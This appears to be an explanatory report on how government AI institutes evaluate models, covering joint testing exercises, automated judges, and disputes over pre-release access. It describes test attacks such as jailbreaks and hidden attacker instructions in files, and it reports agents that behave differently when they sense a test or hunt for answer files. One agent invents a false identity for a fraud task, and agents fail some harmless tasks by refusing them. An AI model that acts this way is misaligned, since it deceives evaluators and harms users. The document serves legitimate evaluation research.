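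CAISI took comments until 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argued that accuracy alone is not enough. It came from researchers who had been studying the reliability of AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. A model that gets nine tasks in ten right may still be unsuitable for a job if nobody can tell which task it will get wrong.

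*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has sections corresponding to the first two parts of the American draft but does not cover how to interpret results. It is for third-party evaluators, who neither built the model nor plan to sell it, and it covers automated evaluations, in which software or a judge model marks the answers. It assumes that the evaluator will use existing tests.

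The members left out red-teaming, agents, studies of whether AI helps people do harmful tasks, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Governments worry about these more than about exam-style questions, especially since agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. The members argue that new evaluators will probably begin with automated tests, and the members plan to turn to agents next.

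### The guidance step by step

**Objectives.** The evaluator first writes down why the test is needed, then defines exactly what it should measure, for example the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The evaluator should also record any part of that ability the test does not cover. The next step is to survey existing benchmarks and inspect some of their questions by hand. If all the best models score near the top of a benchmark, it can no longer separate them. If a benchmark has been on the internet for years, it may have ended up in a model's training data, and the model may be reproducing memorized answers instead of working them out.

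Evaluators should also decide deliberately whether to use automated marking. It draws people towards measuring what software can score easily, which may not be what they wanted to know. The members recommend checking automated marks against human judgements on a representative sample.

To keep scores comparable, the network's members hold that marking should always follow the same criteria, so that a difference in scores reflects the answers and not the marker. The conditions under which a model answers may vary with the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know which of two models handles a particular prompt better gives both models that prompt, but measuring each model's best performance may require different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hold back the other.

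**Elicitation.** Evaluators who keep adjusting a prompt until the score rises may only be fitting it to the test questions. To avoid this, they can split the questions into three sets with no overlap. They try out ideas on two to five questions, refine the prompts and settings on roughly 70–80% of the total, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the reported score. The members call failure to separate the data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

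Scoring a model on fewer questions makes the result less precise. A quarter of a 200-question benchmark is 50 questions. If the model answers each once and gets about half right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The members say the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. A small institute using a small benchmark still has to choose between a well-tuned prompt and a precise score.

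The evaluator should also record the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, though answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. Other settings to record are how much reasoning the model does before it answers, how many attempts it gets, whether its safeguards are on, and which company's servers run it. The company matters because two providers can offer versions of the same model with materially different abilities.

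**Conduct and logging.** Evaluators should start with small runs to catch errors before paying for a full one. They should keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs and, if a judge model is used, its reasoning. They should also record the model version, provider, exact version of the test code and every setting. Without this information, an average score is very hard for anyone else to check.

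The members then describe what to look for in the logs. A model with internet access may search for the answers, or find a solution file that someone left in the test environment. It may behave differently when something in the question suggests a test, without mentioning that it has noticed. A provider may also be running a degraded copy of the model. To catch this, the members suggest comparing results from the exploratory set with the developer's published scores. This check is weak because, with five questions, each answer moves the score by 20 points. It could also lead an independent evaluator to treat the developer's figure as the correct one.

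### How two careful evaluators can disagree

Suppose two institutes test the same model on the same cybersecurity questions with the same answer key. One wants to know how reliable the model would be as an assistant to office staff, while the other wants to know the most a determined attacker could get out of it. Both let the model try each question five times, as the guidance allows, and document everything.

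| Choice | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reliability in ordinary use | Upper limit of misuse |
| Prompt | What a typical user would write | Tuned for the best result |
| Safeguards | On | Off |
| Score for each question | Average of five attempts | Correct if any of five attempts succeeds |
| Published result | 40% | 92% |

If the prompts and safeguards make no difference and the model has a 40% chance of success on every attempt, institute A reports 40%. The chance that all five attempts fail is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%, so institute B reports the 92% chance that at least one succeeds. The whole gap comes from how the institutes count successes, and they could have obtained it from identical transcripts.

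Real benchmarks give less extreme results because some questions are harder than others. If the model always solved the same 40% of the questions and always failed the rest, both institutes would report 40%.

Adding a margin of error doesn't solve the problem, because the two institutes may calculate it for different things. In its statistical work, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider class of questions they represent. The second is usually less certain, since another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Two institutes could therefore correctly report different margins for the same score.

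A reader with institute B's full logs could average the attempts and recover the 40%. But the guidance only requires evaluators to keep their logs, not to publish them, so a third country would have to ask for them. If the prompts or safeguards had also affected the results, as they usually do, one institute would have to rerun the test under the other's conditions.

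## What happened when several institutes tested the same models

Three members of the Network tested one model together in the autumn of 2024, and their first scores on a set of school arithmetic problems differed by up to 6.5 percentage points. Most of that gap came from differences in how their software handled the model's answers. The Network published two larger joint testing exercises in 2025, one in February on chatbots in ten languages and one in July on agents that use tools.

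All the models the Network has named date from 2024, so readers can infer little from their scores about the AI systems of late 2026. The results that remain useful are about testing methods, especially which choices change a score and how far evaluators can trust an AI judge.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models in each strand |
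| Tasks | School arithmetic, reading comprehension, multilingual exam questions | Harmful requests; cybersecurity challenges | Fraud and data leakage by agents; cybersecurity challenges |
| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10, including English | 9, including English, for fraud and leakage |
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
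| Members that ran models | The three leaders | The three leaders and Australia | The two leaders, Australia, the EU, France and South Korea |

### The pilot

Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes met weekly in October and November 2024 to test Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from the US company Meta. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, published by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the work. They used three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes some questions with no answer, to see whether the model invents one. MMMLU compares a model's performance in fourteen languages. The testers knew that the first two were probably too easy for good models, but they chose them because they wanted to learn how to run a test together.

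On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved problems and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore measured 89.9% correct, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, even though Singapore and the United States had used the same eight examples. The three teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Britain's score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, a gap larger than the stated margins of error. Britain's use of different examples may explain it.

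If Singapore's institute had worked alone, it would have had little reason to doubt its score of 89.9%. Comparing it with a second score revealed the problem, and the logs made it possible to find the cause.

The scores on SQuAD2.0 differed more, this time because the institutes prompted the model differently and not because of a mistake. The benchmark's F1 score combines how much of an answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. The British institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and got 73.3. The Singaporean institute added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time tuning detailed instructions and got 82.7. All three scores were sound, but they measured slightly different things, so debugging couldn't reconcile them. The institutes found that reporting the spread of scores across prompting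 methods described the model more fully than any single score.

Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had written its examples of reasoning in English for every language, so the test itself may have widened the gap. After discussing the results, the members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

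### Ten languages on one platform

The second exercise put that conclusion into practice. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (wording a request to get around a model's safeguards). Members translated the prompts into nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Some languages got only part of the set.

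Singapore ran the tests in every language on Moonshot, its open-source testing software, and sent the answers to the other members with a marking guide. Their native speakers decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and a judge model marked the same answers. By the human marks, one of the two models gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, even in Japanese and Mandarin, and were weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in at least one other language.

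The judge model was less reliable in some languages than in others. Its marks differed from the human markers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay. Cantonese had an easier test set because the Canadian institute covered only privacy and intellectual property in that language. Jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages.

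The judge most often erred by accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model listed practical requirements and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human marker thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

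Translation changed some questions altogether. The Canadian team marked the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt, meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, failed as a test because Canadian copyright in his work expired in 2016.

Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity, summarised in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The British institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on 13,000 prompts from a French government benchmark, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea translated the material. Everyone agreed the prompts in advance and read the transcripts in Inspect, the British software. This saved much of the time the pilot's teams had spent reconciling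 their set-ups afterwards.

Running the tests in one place makes faults harder to detect, a drawback the members' summary doesn't discuss. In the pilot, a second and third score exposed the fault in Singapore's first result. In the multilingual strand, a similar fault could have affected all ten languages equally, and the comparison between them would still have looked normal. Japan and Australia each reran the tests in one language, which provided some protection. Singapore also repeated some tests itself, but using the same software would probably have reproduced the same fault.

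### Agents, fraud and leaked data

The third exercise tested AI agents. Members published it to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States did not take part, although the testers used its institute's version of Cybench. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, stresses that members wanted to improve the tests, not to rank models.

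Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two models acting as agents. Agent A was a larger model with closed weights, and agent B was a smaller one with open weights. They worked in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The testers gave them simulated tools so they could not send real money or emails.

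The agents faced three situations:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent should refuse.
- The user makes a harmless request, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction from an attacker, for instance to send the user's data elsewhere. The agent should ignore it.
- The user makes a harmless request that the agent could carry out dangerously. It might have to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contains a password.

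The testers adapted most of the tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. The published list adds up to 158 tasks, although Seah and colleagues give the total as 156.

Human markers read each agent's reasoning, every tool use and the final answer. Agent A passed 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language, and averaged about 46%. Agent B passed 14–35% and averaged about 23%. In February's conversational tests, one group of results had reached 99%.

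These rates include tasks in which an agent refused a harmless request or couldn't work the tools, as well as tasks in which it caused harm. In English, the agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the harmless tasks. An agent could also look safe because it was incompetent. The Canadian team found that in Farsi the agents often started a harmful task and then failed to finish it. It expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

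Agents sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation. One invented a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, then advised using such "simulations" responsibly. A poorly designed test tool could also mislead the agents. They naturally tried the usual search terms for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but the simulated search tool didn't accept them.

A shared marking guide did not remove every difference between the teams. In the same report, the Canadian team gives agent A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while the French team gives 60%. The two teams may have treated unclassifiable answers differently.

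### How far an AI judge can shift a score

Two more models, C and D, served as judges in the third exercise. Depending on the language, judge C disagreed with the human markers on 15–36% of tasks and judge D on 23–41%. Disagreement was generally greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Seah and colleagues left out tasks that the human markers could not classify as a pass or a fail, and many of those were hard cases.

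Suppose an automated judge disagrees with people on 30% of 158 tasks, or about 47 verdicts, and people passed 79 of the tasks (50%). The judge would pass 126 tasks (80%) if all its errors were lenient, and 32 (20%) if they were all strict. If the errors split almost evenly, the pass rate would stay close to 50%, and readers couldn't tell from the summary that the judge got nearly a third of the tasks wrong.

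The real judges were mostly too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human markers. In Farsi, judge D was lenient about fraud and slightly strict about leaks. Because the errors vary in this way, an institute has to measure them in each language and for each kind of task, rather than subtract a fixed amount from a judge's scores. That means paying people to mark many answers, which reduces the savings from automation.

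Some of the judges' mistakes were basic. One task told an agent to transfer money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In other cases an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People failed the agent for starting, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. One judge recorded an "outright refusal" even though it had noted that the agent began the task.

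Errors like these can make a finding impossible to interpret. South Korea's institute tested models of different sizes, using the same two judges. Larger models generally passed more often, but one did worse on fraud than a smaller model from the same family. Seah and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a real difference in behaviour or mislabelling by the judges.

Human markers may also disagree with each other about what counts as harm, for example when an agent sends personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, so a discrepancy isn't always the judge's error. The higher discrepancy rates in the third exercise may also be partly due to the marking procedure. After the second exercise, participants asked for the judge's verdicts to be left off the human markers' sheets so they wouldn't influence the marking. If the verdicts had made earlier markers more likely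 to agree with the judge, the February figures understate the disagreement. Nobody can separate these effects, because the tasks, models and some of the languages changed as well.

These results support the advice in the Network's guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), to check automated marks against human ones. They also suggest that a single check in English is not enough.

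### One baseline, one change at a time

The cybersecurity strand of the third exercise was closer to a controlled experiment. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia's team tested two open models, E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of 79 challenges. They started from a common baseline, with ten attempts at each task, the same tools and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). They then varied one setting at a time, such as the temperature, the prompt or the available tools.

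They analysed the runs with HiBayES, software from the British institute that fits a hierarchical Bayesian model. This statistical model starts from a loose assumption that a setting has no effect, then uses the data to estimate a range of plausible effects. "Hierarchical" means that it treats each task as part of a benchmark, so ten attempts at one puzzle don't count as evidence about ten different puzzles.

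The choice of benchmark affected scores the most. In one set of baseline runs, model E solved 67.5% of InterCode tasks and 10.5% of Cybench tasks, while model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Each model's score differed by around 50 points between the benchmarks, while the two models differed by at most 11 points on the same benchmark. A minister who hears that a model "solves two-thirds of hacking tasks" therefore learns very little without knowing which benchmark was used.

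Removing a tool or changing the prompt had no statistically significant effect on success. When the testers removed the Python tool, for example, the agents often ran Python from the command line instead. A higher temperature reduced the success of one of the two models. Seah and colleagues call it model E in their analysis but model F in their recommendations. This looks like a labeling error, but it would mislead an institute that read only the recommendations.

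Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E often used up its allowance repeating itself, and model F tended to give up early. More attempts made the average success rate more certain, but the gain levelled off after about the fifth. On InterCode, though, 49% of tasks for model E and 57% for model F were solved on some attempts but not others. The score on such tasks depends heavily on whether an institute counts a task as solved after any one success or averages the attempts.

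The transcripts also revealed faults in the tests. The instructions for one InterCode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this error. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or a broken connection, in 13% of model E's failures and 40% of model F's. Some of those tasks could still be solved in other ways, so the search doesn't show how many failures the faults caused.

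Three institutes using the same set-up can still have this problem. If they all download the same broken task, they can reproduce one another's results exactly and all underestimate the model's hacking ability. Matching scores show that they ran the same procedure, but somebody still has to read the transcripts to find out whether it measured that ability.

### Who ran the models

Some members had much more control over the tests than others, although the exercises were meant to pool the members' skills. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) used the public reports to record each institute's role in each exercise. Its 29 records cover ten members in the first two exercises and nine in the third, which excludes the United States. Seven records are blank because the pilot's report names only the three leaders.

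| Institute | Exercises it led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it designed new parts without leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | All three | All three | None |
| United States | Pilot | Pilot | None |
| Japan | February 2025 | February 2025 | None |
| Australia | None | Both in 2025 | Both in 2025 |
| France | None | July 2025 | Both in 2025 |
| South Korea | None | July 2025 | July 2025 |
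| EU AI Office | None | July 2025 | None |
| Kenya | None | None | July 2025 |
| Canada | None | None | None |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran the models in it. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any exercise. Canada is a rich country, so national income can't fully explain which countries ran models.

Adan and colleagues separate two kinds of authority. An institute with design authority decides what to test and how to score it. An institute with infrastructure authority controls the computing power, data, money and access to models that the test needs. An institute can have one without the other. In July 2025, for instance, the EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

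Kenya's role, by contrast, grew. In February 2025 its staff marked and analysed Kiswahili answers. By July they were also writing fraud tasks and the accompanying tools, which added risks familiar in East Africa to the test. Singapore still ran those tasks and used its own scoring rules to decide what counted as a pass. Adan and colleagues describe Kenya as having authority over content within a framework that somebody else controls. They found no record that Kenya could rerun or keep using the tests on its own.

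Adan and colleagues compared this with twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, two of which were Kenya's parts in the joint exercises. Teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence, while the two with high independence controlled both. The researchers admit that this result is partly built into their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. One of the two highly independent teams, Sunbird AI in Uganda, tested speech recognition with about 20 hours of grant-funded time on high-end chips. Its work still shows that running an evaluation independently need not require a large data centre.

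They would remedy this by changing the terms of participation. Each member would get models and computing power directly and would lead at least one strand, including its scoring. Members could publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped build. The organisers would put access terms covering several years in writing and check automated judges in each language.

Adan and colleagues argue mainly from fairness and independence, but the pilot also provides a scientific argument for the same remedy. Singapore discovered its error because two other institutes had run the same test. If Kenya could run the Kiswahili tests itself, it could provide a second check on Singapore's results as well as translations. Secrecy was only a minor obstacle in these exercises because most of the tested models had open weights. Separate runs would take more staff time, computing and effort to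 reconcile results, which members saved by using one platform. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a central run and have each member repeat a sample of it on its own equipment.

The records don't show whether any institute wanted a larger role. Canada and Kenya may have chosen to specialise in language work. "Not documented" means only that the reports don't mention a task, and they tend to describe the leaders' work most fully. Sources also disagree about who led the third exercise. Adan and colleagues list Japan as a contributor, while the Australian department names it as one of the leaders.

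Adan and colleagues also suggest, less convincingly, that those best placed to notice the automated judges' failures had little say over the instruments. They note that the judges did worst in the languages of the participants with the least control. But Singapore, which ran the tests, also wrote the analysis for Hindi, one of the three worst languages. In the February exercise, Kenya had a smaller role, yet the judge disagreed with people on no more than 5% of the Kiswahili answers. The type of task and the judges' command of the language could account for much of the pattern. Adan and colleagues accept that their records can't establish a cause.

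### How comparable the results have become

The exercises show that institutes can explain a gap between their scores, and sometimes close it, if they share code and logs. They also show that agreeing on the set-up first saves work. No exercise has shown that two institutes can follow the same written instructions, without talking to each other, and get the same result. The pilot's teams met every week, and the cybersecurity teams worked from a common set-up. A country outside the Network has only the published report, so a test of that kind would help it much more in deciding whether to rely on the findings.

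None of the exercises involved an unreleased model. The pilot and the February tests used open models, so members did not have to negotiate pre-deployment access. That was sensible for a first joint attempt, but it leaves open whether ten governments could compare results when a developer restricts what each of them may see, or when they have only a few days before release to trace a discrepancy.

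The exercises also left out the gravest risks. None tested whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or whether it would resist human control. The hacking challenges come closest, but they are puzzles in a closed environment. The fraud and leakage tasks deal with common crimes, which suits a group that wants to publish its materials. Institutes could not share a working test for weapons knowledge as freely as Singapore shared its prompts.

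Some lessons about method, particularly the need to read transcripts and check judges, should carry over to those areas, but specific settings such as token limits may not. The finding that extra tokens hardly helped came from two models that failed most of the harder tasks, and Seah and colleagues warn that a limit set too low could hide what a more capable model can do.

Researchers outside the Network are also cautious. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, says that testing a whole system or several agents together adds many more sources of variation. The joint exercises have not gone beyond single agents with simulated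 tools.

The Network published its second exercise three months after the pilot and its third five months after that. Adan and colleagues looked for later exercises and had found none by October 2026. The AI Security Institute mentions no new exercise in its account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul. Members may have run tests that they haven't published, but there is no public record of them testing a model together since the summer of 2025.

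## Access to models and the limits on sharing results

Governments most want to know about unreleased models, but the Network's joint exercises included none. An institute needs the developer's consent to test such a model and, since the summer of 2026, may also have to wait for the US government.

### What each level of access allows

Anyone can test a released model through the chat window or programming interface that customers use. Evaluators see the inputs and outputs, with the developer's filters switched on. This is enough to prove that a user can get something harmful from the product. Academics in Italy got a model to give bomb-related instructions by phrasing their requests as poetry, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

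Proving that a model is safe is much harder than proving that it is unsafe. If 300 attempts all fail, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of attempts) puts the true success rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. An attacker who automates 10,000 attempts could still expect up to 100 successes. The estimate also holds only for attempts like the evaluator's, and an attacker may use a different method, such as phrasing the request as a poem.

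Pre-deployment access lets an outside evaluator test a model before its release. The evaluator may get no more access than a customer would, although developers sometimes switch off safeguards for the tests. The main advantage of testing at this stage is that the developer can still fix a fault or postpone the launch. The evaluator's conclusions apply to the version it received, so some may no longer hold if the developer later trains the model further or adds a filter.

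Access to a model's internals can include its weights, its unedited reasoning, or the design of its safeguards. With the weights, evaluators can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, to estimate what someone who stole it could do. They can also look for signs that the model detects when it is being tested. They still can't rule out abilities that testing failed to reveal, but they have better evidence of why the model behaved as it did.

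Developers have given governments some of this deeper access. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work with the British and American institutes to test and strengthen the companies' safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic concluded deeper access could help government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses.

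### From the developer to the public

A developer might find that an unreleased model can break into a simulated company network, and show the institute in its home country a record of the prompts, tools and steps involved. Their testing agreement can limit who reads the record and how long the institute keeps it, and can require the developer's approval before anything is published. The developer has a reason to insist on such terms even with a friendly government, because trade-secret law generally protects secrets only if their owner takes reasonable steps to guard them.

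Competition law matters more when developers deal with each other. In the United States and the EU, rivals may not agree to restrict competition, and exchanging launch plans or future prices can itself be illegal. Warning a rival about an attack method carries much less legal risk than agreeing with that rival to delay a product. An institute can collect results from each company separately, provided competitors do not learn one another's plans through it.

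If the home institute then wants to send the record abroad, the contract may require the developer's consent for that too. If officials have classified the finding, foreign colleagues need a clearance that the originating government recognises. Export controls may also cover the model or technical details about it. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States, so inviting a foreign scientist to Washington doesn't remove the need for a licence.

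At publication, the main obstacle becomes the danger of the information itself. A conclusion alone is easier to release than the full record behind it.

The public learned of one such conclusion in April 2026, after Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos was too dangerous for general release. CEPA, a US think tank, writes that the British institute was the only non-American body with access to judge the model's safety, and that it published a warning about the model's hacking ability within a week. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated network attack, and later clarified that the simulation represented a corporate network. According to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*, the Bank of England, the Treasury and other authorities planned a meeting about the threat to finance.

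Anthropic gave the model to the British evaluators directly, so that finding did not have to pass through the American institute. Other tests are less visible. When asked in a January 2026 parliamentary question about access to the newest models from four American companies, Narayan said that the government gives no "running commentary" on what it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A foreign institute that reads only public documents may therefore not know that there is a result to ask for.

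### Voluntary agreements and the Commission's powers

In Britain and the United States, early access depends on voluntary agreements. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to test models before and after release. In a memorandum that October, the president directed the institute to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, according to FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead*.

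In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the voluntary agreements would become mandatory and that he was confident Trump would not object, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. On 18 November 2026 *Guardrails for growth*, from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of a legal power to access models among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants a regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks of safety claims and stop a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Keeping the two separate might encourage developers to stay candid with the institute, though they would know that its findings could reach the regulator.

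The European Commission has had such a power since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It may ask for access through a programming interface (API) or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint outside experts to do the work. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

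Article 78 limits what happens to the information afterwards. The Commission and everyone else involved must protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and classified material. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary and must delete the data when they no longer need it. They can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if a confidentiality arrangement guarantees adequate protection. Most of the Network's members are not regulators, so it is unclear how easily the Commission could use this provision to send them a result. The confidentiality duties don't prevent authorities from issuing warnings.

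The Commission's power has the greatest advantage over British and American arrangements when a developer with a product on the market does not want to cooperate. Voluntary access works better for early tests. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place those models on the EU market, so a model available only to selected American organisations probably falls outside them.

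### How Washington restricted British testing

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, the Trump administration asked developers to give the US government access to new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) explains that the scheme is voluntary and that a classified benchmark of hacking ability determines which models it covers. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days. A foreign institute is at best one of the other trusted partners, so it can get access only after the US government.

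Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department legally barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the stated grounds as concern about technologies "essential to the national security of the United States" and a disputed security flaw that adversaries might exploit.

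The order covered two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with checks on users' nationality, while only approved organisations could use Mythos 5. The British institute had done its early tests by then. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release.

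Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that this was not the company's "preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving the British institute access. The Financial Times reported that it was the first major model to bypass the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic had restricted the model to a set of US organisations. Its announcement said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

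Henry de Zoete, director of the UK institute that tests AI models, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. British officials feared that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). In public, the government played down the loss of access. A spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

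On 24 September, Politico reported a wider policy, under which the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US authorities had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

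According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment. The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spent the week at the United Nations promoting the institute as a leader in global AI safety. The British government replied that the institute still worked closely with both companies and that "no country can tackle [the risks] alone".

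The public accounts do not explain why Britain could test Astra if the policy covered every new model, though Washington may have finished its own review in time. Nor do they prove that the White House request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* connects these launches with the request, but neither company confirmed to ITPro that it had withheld the models.

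Narayan announced in a speech on 12 October that Britain would have access after all. He said the government had worked with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and mentioned talks at the UN and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland (quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). The Telegraph had already reported that the White House changed course after Narayan lobbied for it, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

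Narayan named only one model under test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the September reports had not listed Google among the companies that received the request. A Reuters report in The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, noted that he did not specify all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. His announcement therefore does not show that the institute has tested Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reports.

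### Depending on another government's permission

The American argument for going first has some force. Around 50 organisations used the original Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown software flaws, according to R&D World, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. A government has good reason to want such flaws fixed before more people can find them. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group founded by former Trump officials, argues that the US government must put Americans' security first.

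However, British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and giving a few dozen government evaluators access is far less risky than a public release. Chatham House doubts that such restrictions will stop the technology from spreading, and notes that a clampdown just before release does not slow development. The America First Policy Institute itself points out that companies use their best models internally for months before anyone outside hears of them, so a review shortly before release comes late.

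A law giving the British institute a right of access would only partly solve the problem. It could force a company that sells a model in Britain to let the institute test it. But if the US government forbade the export, the company could obey both governments by not offering the model in Britain. The Commission would face the same difficulty, since it can fine a developer but cannot issue an American export licence.

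In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared institutions like his to the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833 with four inspectors. Unlike those inspectors, who had a legal right to enter the mills, the AI Security Institute needs an invitation, which a foreign government can delay.

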